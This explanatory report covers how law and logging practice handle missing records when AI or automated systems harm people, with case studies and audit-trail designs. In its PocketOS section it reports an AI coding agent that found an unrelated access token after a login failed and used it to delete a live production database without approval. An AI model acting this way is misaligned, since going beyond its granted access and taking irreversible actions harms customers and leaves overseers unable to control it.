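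This procedure could also apply to the model provider. The GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain personal data and other necessary information from processors as well as controllers. If the software firm holds only an encrypted block of the model's reasoning, the authority could ask the company with the key to decrypt it. Decryption is possible only if the block still exists, and neither ruling specifies how long companies must keep the record of a decision.

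### When a defective product causes injury

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, goes further by penalizing parties that withhold evidence. It covers software and AI systems, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) explains, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

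The directive probably wouldn't help the clerk. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss, such as a lost salary, doesn't trigger liability by itself. The clerk might have a claim if the rejection led to a diagnosed illness, but would still have to link the illness to the tool.

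The same fault in another product could easily qualify. Suppose a health app reads hospital letters and answers patients' questions. Its parser loses the page of a letter that mentions a penicillin allergy. The app then tells the patient that some leftover penicillin is safe to take, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A copy of the letter and a screenshot of the reply might be enough. The court can then order the app's maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the maker refuses to hand over the parsed text, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume this if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

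Another presumption applies if the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and can show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Businesses are nervous about them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), an industry group has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should interpret them.

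The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the company has. If the app's maker deleted the parsed text after 90 days under its normal policy, and the patient complained in month 7, the maker isn't withholding anything. The patient would have to rely on the presumptions for obvious malfunction or complexity. A court must also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the preamble extends this to products that lack logging functions required by law. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system that can't log could be presumed defective for that reason. It is less clear whether the presumption would apply to a system that logged properly but whose maker deleted the logs.

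Makers of defective components are liable too. A component can be software or a connected digital service, so a model that an app uses through an API probably counts as one. The model provider would be liable if a defect in the model made the app defective and the app's maker had integrated the model or agreed to its use. Here the fault was in the parser, so the patient could claim the full amount from the app's maker or, if a separate company made the parser, from that company. Liability caps in the contracts between those companies don't limit the patient's claim.

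The choice of defendant also affects which evidence the patient can obtain. If only the model provider has the decisive record, suing the app's maker won't produce it, and the maker's failure to disclose it won't trigger the presumption. The patient would also need a plausible claim against the model provider.

Some member states may miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for adopting the rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. In a later count, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the rules and that twelve others, including Germany and Italy, had drafts. France and Spain hadn't started by the end of 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. A person generally can't enforce a directive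 against a private company until national law contains it, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline could miss out on the new presumptions even if the app reached the market after that date.

### Discovery in the United States

In American courts, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Either side can also subpoena companies that aren't part of the lawsuit, so a model provider may have to produce a record even if it isn't liable for the harm. The provider can object that the request is too broad or burdensome.

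A court can order a model provider to stop deleting records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers on standard terms, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

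OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. After the parties reached an agreement, OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026.

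If the clerk's score had come from OpenAI's standard API in June 2025, a court order in a newspaper's copyright case would have required OpenAI to keep the reply, but wouldn't have entitled the clerk to see it. Under zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no saved reply. The order was also a blunt way to preserve evidence, because it made OpenAI keep the private conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case.

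*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is much closer to the clerk's situation. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every application failed. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates.

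In May 2025, the judge in the Workday case let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, who could choose to join. Workday had said in court papers that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July, she extended the group to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates.

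That list was necessary because Workday and its customers each hold part of the evidence. Workday knows how its software ranks people and which features each customer has enabled. An employer knows what it asked for, whether its recruiters followed the recommendation and whom it hired. The applicants may need evidence from both to show that a recommendation led to a rejection. The employers aren't defendants, and although the applicants' lawyers can subpoena them, doing so for thousands of employers would be slow and expensive.

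The agency theory probably wouldn't make a model provider liable for answering a screening firm's API requests, since no employer has delegated hiring to the provider. A subpoena could still reach the provider's records if they hadn't been deleted.

### Who loses when the record is missing

In one respect, older EU discrimination law favours applicants more than any of the newer rules do. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the Court of Justice held that an employer needn't reveal whom it hired, but that refusing all information can count as one of those facts. If the parser dropped the second page of every long CV, figures showing that the tool rejected older applicants far more often could shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would then need the logs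 to defend itself.

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses irreplaceable electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

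| Rule | A company has the record but withholds it | Nobody has the record any more |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The employer can often give an adequate explanation without it | The applicant loses |
| GDPR | An authority or court can demand it | Mostly the applicant loses, though the employer must still show that it handled the data lawfully |
| EU discrimination law | The refusal can count against the employer | The employer loses if other facts suggest discrimination |
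| Product Liability Directive | The court presumes a defect | The injured person loses unless another presumption applies |
| US discovery | The court can order disclosure and punish refusal | The applicant usually loses if the company deleted it before it could expect a lawsuit |

For a single failure like the clerk's, with no wider pattern, routine deletion therefore favours the companies under all of these rules. The software firm deleted its log after 90 days, before anyone had complained, and a court is unlikely to treat that as hiding evidence. A complaint on day 20 would have obliged the firm to keep the log, at least in the United States, if it made a lawsuit reasonably likely. But nothing in the rejection email suggested that a page was missing, so the clerk had no reason to complain that early.

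## Cases in which nobody gave an adequate account

The clerk's case is invented, but real people have also asked how a system reached a result and received no adequate answer. Some of the companies lacked the evidence to explain what had happened, while others could have explained and didn't. Someone who gets a vague reply usually can't tell which of these happened.

The evidence can fail in four ways. It may be that nobody made a record, that somebody deleted it, or that another organisation holds it. People may also have the record but be unable to tell from it why the system acted as it did.

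The cases below include all four failures, but we can't tell from them how common each one is. They became public because somebody sued, a journalist asked questions or a company published its own account. When an applicant never hears about a missing page, none of these things happens. Two of the cases involve older software, a statistical model in Houston and an accounting system in British post offices, but in both an organisation relied on another company's system when it acted against people.

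### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways, spent months asking for the difference, and then took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

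In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decisive record was Moffatt's own screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Rivers notes in the tribunal's decision that the airline "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot", so he used a general definition of the word. He doesn't name a supplier or state whether the chatbot used a language model. The chatbot may not have used one, since the conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

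The airline did not explain its chatbot, but nothing in the decision suggests that it couldn't have. In February 2023, a staff member admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised that the airline would use the complaint to update the chatbot. It is unclear from the decision whether Air Canada kept a log of the conversation.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline's defence based on contract terms failed because it hadn't supplied them. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

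Moffatt could win without learning why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the wrong answer was itself the harm and Moffatt had a copy. The clerk saw only a rejection email, and a screenshot of it would prove the rejection but not show the score behind it.

### Medical recordings that the supplier erased

Nabla sells a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. The tool is built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* reported that Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what the company's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". Doctors therefore couldn't check a suspicious sentence against the recording. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

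That left the health provider with a transcript or a summary and nothing to compare it with. OpenAI probably had no copy of the audio either, because it has published Whisper's weights and companies can run the model without sending recordings to OpenAI. OpenAI had warned customers not to use Whisper in "high-risk domains", according to Fortune (2024).

Estimates of how often Whisper invents text vary widely. Fortune cites a University of Michigan researcher who found invented text in 8 of every 10 transcripts of public meetings he inspected. *Doctors Are Using AI to Transcribe Conversations With Patients* (Shibu, 2024) reports a study that found it in the transcripts of 312 of 13,140 audio clips, or 2.4%. Much of the difference may be due to length, since a transcript of a whole meeting has many more places for an error than that of a short clip.

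Neither figure measures Nabla's product. Nabla replied that it had trained its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the study's problem clips and concluded that it was "immune to the specific issues" the researchers had found. Nabla reported 187 such clips, or 1.4% of the total, while Shibu's article gives 312. The two numbers may be counts of different things, such as clips and faulty transcripts, if the researchers ran some clips more than once.

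Nabla's test is useful evidence about its model, although the company ran it itself. It can't settle what a patient said at one appointment. If a note mentions a drug that the patient doesn't remember discussing, the doctor and the patient have only their memories to check it against. This is a clear case of "could not explain", caused by a deliberate choice to delete the audio. A lack of proven errors would also be weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because the audio needed to prove an error would no longer exist.

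The choice had a reasonable motive. Recordings of medical visits are among the most sensitive personal data, and a collection of 7 million would attract thieves. But a doctor who checks the note the same afternoon needs the recording for only a few hours. Keeping each recording until the doctor signed the note would have preserved the most valuable check, with much less risk than keeping it for years.

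### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011, the public school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. A software company, SAS, calculated the teachers' scores with a statistical system called EVAAS. The district defined teachers with very low scores as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

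According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS had the source code and the rules for calculating a score, and refused to show them to the district or the teachers. The district had the results, but admitted that it didn't check them and hadn't hired anybody else to do so. A teacher received a general description of the method and a list of the students whose results counted.

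When the teachers' lawyers demanded the rest, the Houston district answered that the material was "not in the custody, control, or possession of the District". The district was ending teachers' contracts, yet it could truthfully say that it had nothing more to hand over. A similar condition about control limits the AI Act's duties to keep logs.

No teacher could recalculate a score from the information provided. The union's expert couldn't either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get. A small error could change a teacher's rating, because the categories had fixed cutoffs. A teacher who scored −2.01 fell into the lowest category, while one who scored −1.99 didn't, though the expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.

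Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The court concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify her own. A missing page in the clerk's CV is simpler to correct because adding it doesn't change the other applicants' scores.

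Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the federal government had dismissed after drug tests. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. A description of the laboratory's usual methods wasn't enough, and Smith thought the same of the district's leaflets about EVAAS. He did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. He said the remedy was to overturn the policy when a public agency bases such decisions on an algorithm too secret to challenge.

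The court allowed only the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to continue. It dismissed their other claims, including one that the scoring system was irrational, and did not find that SAS had miscalculated anybody's score. The two sides then settled. The AFT, the national teachers' union, announced that the district had agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs.

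The district could not explain the scores, while SAS could have explained much more but chose not to. The teachers had a legal protection that the clerk wouldn't have, because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds public bodies and covered the jobs these teachers already held. A private employer has no such duty to an applicant it turns down.

### Post Office Horizon and the limit on queries

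The UK's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, soon reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. Their contracts made them liable for losses. Computer Weekly reports that courts convicted about 900 of them of financial crimes between 2000 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, and that Fujitsu knew of errors in the system that could cause unexplained losses.

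Fujitsu also held the detailed record of transactions, in an audit archive that only named staff could open. *Management of the Prosecution Support Service for Audit Record Queries* (Thomas, 2007), a draft Fujitsu procedure, allowed requests for this data only from the Post Office's casework manager or a deputy, so a subpostmaster accused of theft couldn't ask for it directly. Each query covered one branch and at most 31 consecutive days, so examining a year at one branch took twelve queries.

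The procedure confirms that there was a yearly limit on queries. Fujitsu would count any query above the limit towards the following year and wouldn't process it until then. Thomas refers to a separate service description for the number. The volume of queries also affected what the Post Office paid, according to a witness statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). The Post Office therefore had two reasons to limit its requests, even when someone's liberty depended on the answer.

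Some Post Office staff had trouble finding the terms. In June 2008, an employee wrote to a colleague that he was looking for a copy of the contract covering queries about banking data and didn't know its reference, only that it had existed for at least four years. The email is in *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)* (Simpson, 2008).

Even when the Post Office asked for the data, it might not have shown whether a software error had occurred. The original queries, which Fujitsu later expanded, returned ten fields, such as the user, time, product and value. A list of sales can show what Horizon recorded, but it may not reveal that a software error made one of the entries. Evidence of errors was more likely to be in the helpdesk calls and fault logs, and Thomas treats the analysis of helpdesk calls as something Fujitsu did on request.

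The limit explains only part of what went wrong. The Post Office could ask for data within its allowance, and Fujitsu ran this service specifically to support prosecutions, so "did not explain" describes both organisations better than "could not". Fujitsu's closing submissions to the inquiry (Fujitsu, 2024) include a section on "Failings in relation to ARQ data" (ARQ stands for audit record query) and another on the Post Office's failures to disclose evidence.

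In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions. The process for requesting data has also changed. Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* includes questions on whether the Post Office wants the data to act against a postmaster and whether the data will help a postmaster obtain compensation. The revision history of *Security Management Service* (Boardman, 2023) lists a new section, added in March 2023, on signing and encrypting data queries. A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the data since the sender signed it.

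Moffatt and the subpostmasters all faced an organisation that had better access to the evidence than they did. The tribunal counted the gaps in the evidence against Air Canada. The subpostmasters paid for shortfalls that nobody could explain, because their contracts made them liable.

### A deleted database and an agent's confession

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The AI Incident Database lists the same date and companies.

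Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. It looked for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The volume held live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

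Railway's account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both posts reproduce the same command, so what the agent did is not in dispute. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that this one had the widest access possible and that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups had been deleted. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

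It is much less clear why the agent chose to delete anything. When Crane asked, it listed the rules it had broken, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it should have asked first. The model wrote this reply after the deletion, so it is only weak evidence of why the agent sent the command, although Crane called it "the agent on the record, in writing". One of the rules it quoted was about changes to a code repository, which is a different kind of operation.

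Part of the confession could be checked. If the agent assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment, that assumption might appear in the text it generated before sending the command. That text would be in Cursor's session log or the model's hidden reasoning, if either survived. Neither post includes an explanation from Cursor or Anthropic, and Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Abdelwahab's explanation, that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, would fit any mistake by a language model.

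Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the command that the agent used had no such delay and asked for no confirmation. Nobody at PocketOS therefore had a chance to approve or refuse the deletion, so there was no approval to log.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers and produced the 16% peak already mentioned. Another corrupted replies from several models. A third, in the software that prepares code for Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

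Users had only their own prompts and the replies. Anthropic had the server settings, the routing information and whatever conversations it had stored. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its internal privacy controls limit engineers' access to those conversations, especially when the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The controls kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to find or reproduce the faults, even when Anthropic had stored them. The controls are still worth having, because they would also keep a curious employee from reading the clerk's CV.

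Privacy was only one cause of the delay, as Anthropic's routine tests also didn't detect the decline. A condensed version of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) adds that complaints jumped on 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it spread requests across servers, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. The fault on Google's chips came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic reversed the relevant change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it hadn't reproduced the fault in that model.

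*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident notice, dates the routing fault from 5 August. The notice described the fault to customers on 9 September and announced the full account on 17 September. If a provider deletes its copy of a request after 30 days, a copy from 5 August is gone by 4 September, five days before the notice described the fault. A customer who then wanted to investigate an early request would have needed its own log.

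Anthropic could not explain the problem for several weeks, then explained it in unusual detail for the service as a whole, giving figures as shares of traffic. On Amazon Bedrock, according to the condensed version, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, far below the overall peak. Misrouted users also tended to stay on the wrong servers, so errors could cluster. An employer that had scored applicants on 31 August could estimate its risk from these figures if it knew which platform its supplier used, but only Anthropic's routing records could show whether a particular request was misrouted.

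### A reconstruction that worked

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes and gives a date for each.

| Change | What users noticed | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Less intelligent answers | 4 March | 7 April |
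| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept removing it | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic still had the material it needed to test these explanations. It had the old system prompt, so it could delete one line at a time and measure the effect. One test showed that the instruction about length reduced performance by 3%. It could also re-examine the code change that introduced the bug. Most importantly, enough users shared examples from their conversations in 2026. The company credits those who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted cases that others could reproduce. In 2025, engineers had struggled to see conversations that nobody had reported.

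The investigation was still slow. Anthropic began it in early March, but its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The bug alone took more than a week to find because two unrelated changes helped to hide it. In response to users' anger, the company defended its openness, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full.

This is also the company's account of its own mistakes, and it explains a pattern of bad results rather than a particular one. A simple log could help a developer link the bug to a specific result. Suppose a session with Opus 4.6 on 2 April had stood idle for more than an hour before the agent made a baffling edit. If the developer had saved the time, the model and the version of Claude Code, they could strongly suspect the bug. With only the edited file, they would have little evidence of the cause.

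Anthropic had a big advantage over anyone investigating the clerk's rejection. It trained the model, ran the servers, built the tool and wrote the system prompt, so it could compare the dates of changes to all of them without asking another company. To investigate the clerk's rejection, the software firm would have to compare its parser updates with the employer's settings and the model provider's server changes, and nobody has all three lists.

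### Sorting the failures

Several cases belong in more than one row, because different records failed in different ways.

| Failure | Case | Record | Could not explain, or did not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never made | Houston | Any check of the scores by the district | The district could not |
| Never made | PocketOS | A person's approval of the deletion | Nobody could, because no approval took place |
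| Deleted | Nabla | Audio of the visit | Nabla could not, after erasing it |
| Held by another party | Houston | SAS's code and rules | The district could not; SAS did not |
| Held by another party | Horizon | Fujitsu's audit data and fault logs | The Post Office and Fujitsu mostly did not |
| Held by another party | Anthropic, 2025 | Routing of individual requests | Customers could not; Anthropic explained the general fault |
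| Available but unable to show why | PocketOS | The command and the agent's confession | PocketOS and Railway could not |
| Unknown | Moffatt | Any log of the chatbot's conversation | Air Canada did not |

Anthropic's stored conversations from 2025 do not fit the table well. The company had them, but its own rules prevented its engineers from accessing them, so for a few weeks it was in much the same position as an outsider.

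The rows also call for different remedies. A longer retention period would have helped Nabla's patients but not Houston's teachers, whose problem was access. Railway's system never requested an approval, so better access wouldn't have produced one. PocketOS could have kept all its logs for ten years and still not learned much more about why the agent chose that command.

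## Ways to join the records up

Suppose that in month 7 all three companies still have their records of the clerk's application. The employer has filed its record under an applicant number, the software firm under a job number and the model provider under a request number, so nobody can match the three. Each company could also have edited its own record. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to fix these problems, and some of the simplest already work.

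| Proposal | What passes between the companies | Problem it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared request identifier | A short code with each request | Records that nobody can match | In commercial use |
| Common trace format | Logs with the same field names | Logs that don't fit together | In use but unfinished |
| Tamper-evident audit trail | Fingerprints of records and pointers to them | Edited or deleted entries | Working prototypes |
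| Signed receipt | The model provider's signed fingerprint of a request and reply | Disputes over what a company sent | Live at a few small services; standards in draft |
| Freeze on notice | A notice that names the request | Routine deletion | Partly law; an automatic version exists only on paper |
| Independent storage | Fingerprints or encrypted copies | A company that controls the evidence against it | In use for website certificates; proposed for AI |

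### Shared identifiers and trace formats

According to its *API Overview*, OpenAI returns a unique code for each API request. Customers can also attach their own code of up to 512 characters, which OpenAI logs on supported endpoints. The software firm could send a random code with the clerk's CV, save OpenAI's code when the reply arrives, and pass both codes to the employer with the score. All three companies could then look up the same event.

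OpenAI offers these codes for troubleshooting. Its support team can use the customer's code to check whether and when a request arrived, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the customer which server or filter handled it. The code is also of little use once OpenAI has deleted the record it refers to. If an agent calls an outside service, that service's records can't be linked to the others unless the agent passes on a code and the service saves it.

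In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discussed a broader version, in which agents carry identifiers visible to the services they deal with, and companies log what agents do. They wanted more research before anyone adopted these measures, partly because of privacy risks. As they point out, a company running an agent may choose not to store what users type.

Records that share a code also need a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines one for traces. A trace consists of *spans*, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model requested. With spans for the parser, the search function and the model call, an engineer could see the clerk's application on a single timeline.

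OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, still marked "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Older software keeps using old field names by default, so two firms can both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce logs that don't match.

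A standard trace can also lack the most important evidence. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software "MAY" capture what a user sends and what the model replies, so the trace need not include the clerk's parsed CV. OpenTelemetry also lets the logging software record its best guess at the model provider, so the trace may list the wrong one. This is a real risk when a cloud host or reseller sits between the deployer and the provider.

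### Audit trails that reveal tampering

Matching records doesn't show that they are genuine. Most proposals for checking authenticity use a *hash*, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian build a record in three layers. In the first, small programs report events as they happen, such as a new prompt, a model call or a triggered filter. Managers enter their approvals and exceptions in the same record, with reasons. The second layer stores the entries in a chain, where each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The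 third layer gives auditors tools to check the chain and pick out, say, every change to the screening tool in March.

Companies don't have to show each other everything. Ojewale and colleagues suggest *signed pointers*, which give the location of an entry and harmless details such as a model version or a hash. The software firm could give the employer a hash of its system prompt and keep the prompt secret. If the firm later showed a judge the prompt, the judge could use the hash to check that it was the one from March. This answers much of the trade-secret objection, but a company could still refuse to open the record. Houston's teachers would still have needed a court to make SAS open its records.

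The three researchers have published a small open-source program that records events, approvals and hashes of requests and replies, and checks the chain. It shows that the design can work, but they haven't tested it in a real investigation. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not what caused what.

A chain can't reveal an event that was never added to it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to one audit ledger at once. The share lost without warning was 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight. Those figures describe one ledger, and a better design would make programs take turns writing to it. A firm could also check for missing records by comparing the number of calls in its log with the number on the model provider's bill, since a gap of 10% would be obvious.

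The other weakness is that a company which controls the whole chain can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, which protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust AWS, a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the company, who can later show whether earlier entries have been altered.

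Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built and tested a version that outsiders can check using little data. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs together, until one hash covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company needs to supply only 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, and can keep the other entries private. The system typically took less than 1.3 milliseconds to process an action. The system doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the entire log.

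### A receipt for the clerk's score

The software firm has a reason to doctor its log. If it added the missing page to its stored copy of the parsed CV, the model would appear to have ignored six years of experience. A receipt from the model provider would expose the change, and the provider wouldn't have to keep the CV.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, designed such a receipt for existing APIs. An adapted version for the clerk would work as follows.

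1. The software firm sends the parsed CV, the instructions and the retrieved documents to the model provider, along with a long random number.
2. The provider runs the model. It calculates one hash from the request and the random number, and another from the reply and the random number.
3. The provider signs a receipt containing both hashes, the model version, the time and the request code. It returns one copy, keeps another, and deletes the text and the random number.
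4. The software firm gives the employer the request, the reply, the random number and the receipt. The employer keeps them for a year.

The random number stops people from guessing the reply from its hash. If the reply is just a score from 0 to 100, anyone with a plain hash could try all 101 possibilities instantly. Guan warns about this, but AEX returns the random number inside the receipt and doesn't use it in the hash of an ordinary reply. A scoring tool would have to keep the number out of the receipt and include it in the hash.

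In month 7, the clerk sues and the employer produces its copy. An expert recalculates the hash of the request, and it matches the receipt. The court then knows that the provider received exactly this text, so page two went missing before the text reached the model. The second hash confirms that the model returned 42 and that nobody changed the number afterwards.

The receipt proves less about the model, because the provider that signed it could be mistaken or lying about which version answered. Guan says AEX can't prove which weights ran or rule out hidden instructions on the provider's side. The receipt also doesn't cover the original PDF or what the recruiter did, so the employer needs its own records of those.

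| The employer's copy | What the court can verify |
|---|---|
| Complete | The exact request and reply, and which version and time the provider signed for |
| Edited later | That the copy is not what the provider received, but not what the original contained |
| Deleted | That some request received some reply, with the version and time the provider signed for |
| Lacks the retrieved documents | The reply, but no part of the request if one hash covers all of it; the CV as well if each part has its own hash |

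If the employer has deleted its copy, the request can't be recovered from the hash alone, but the software firm might be able to rebuild it by running the PDF through the old parser with the old instructions. A matching hash would prove that the rebuilt request was correct to the last character. Even one changed date in the instructions would prevent a match, and nobody could test for a match without the random number.

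The missing documents could change the outcome of the case. Suppose the search function had also fetched the wrong scoring guide, one for a senior post that required ten years' experience. A court that saw only the parsed CV would blame the parser for the whole error. Separate hashes for the CV, the instructions and each document would at least let the court verify the CV and see that something else was missing. They would also let the software firm withhold its instructions from the employer and share only their hash.

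A few companies already issue receipts. Phala, whose service runs models in protected hardware, tells customers to compare a signed receipt with the exact bytes they sent and received. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature covering the model's name, the prompt and the output, which a customer can check only if they have kept the originals. NanoGPT, a reseller, found that receipts from a service called RedPill were gone within a day, and that a reply cut off partway usually had none. With receipts that expire this quickly, a firm that waited for a complaint before fetching the clerk's receipt would be too late.

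AEX has run only against a simulated model provider. All 100 timed runs passed, and checking a simple receipt typically took about half a millisecond, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

Other proposals try to prove which model ran. *AIR v1* (2026) proposes that protected hardware issue a receipt naming the model. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) proposes a simpler receipt without the hardware check. Both are Internet-Drafts, proposals for technical standards that have no official force. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes that providers register their models in advance and tie each call to a registered model, so that customers can check their bills.

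Hashes also help with privacy, because the clerk's CV can stay with the employer, which already has it and has a reason to keep it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents, presents hashes as a way to allow later disclosure without storing personal data in bulk. Somebody still has to store the CV, or the hash is useless, and the hash itself may count as personal data as long as anyone can link it to the clerk.

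### Freezing records on notice

A freeze would let companies keep their short retention periods for most requests. When the clerk complains, the employer sends the request code to the software firm, which forwards it to the model provider. Each company then exempts its record of that request from deletion for, say, six months. Unlike the order in the New York Times case, this freeze would cover only a single exchange.

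Parts of this already exist in law. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask a controller to keep it even after the controller no longer needs it. The American duty to preserve evidence and the AI Act's limits on altering a system after a serious incident also help, though Mahale points out that the Act doesn't name any record the investigation should rely on. None of these rules automatically passes a notice from the employer to the model provider.

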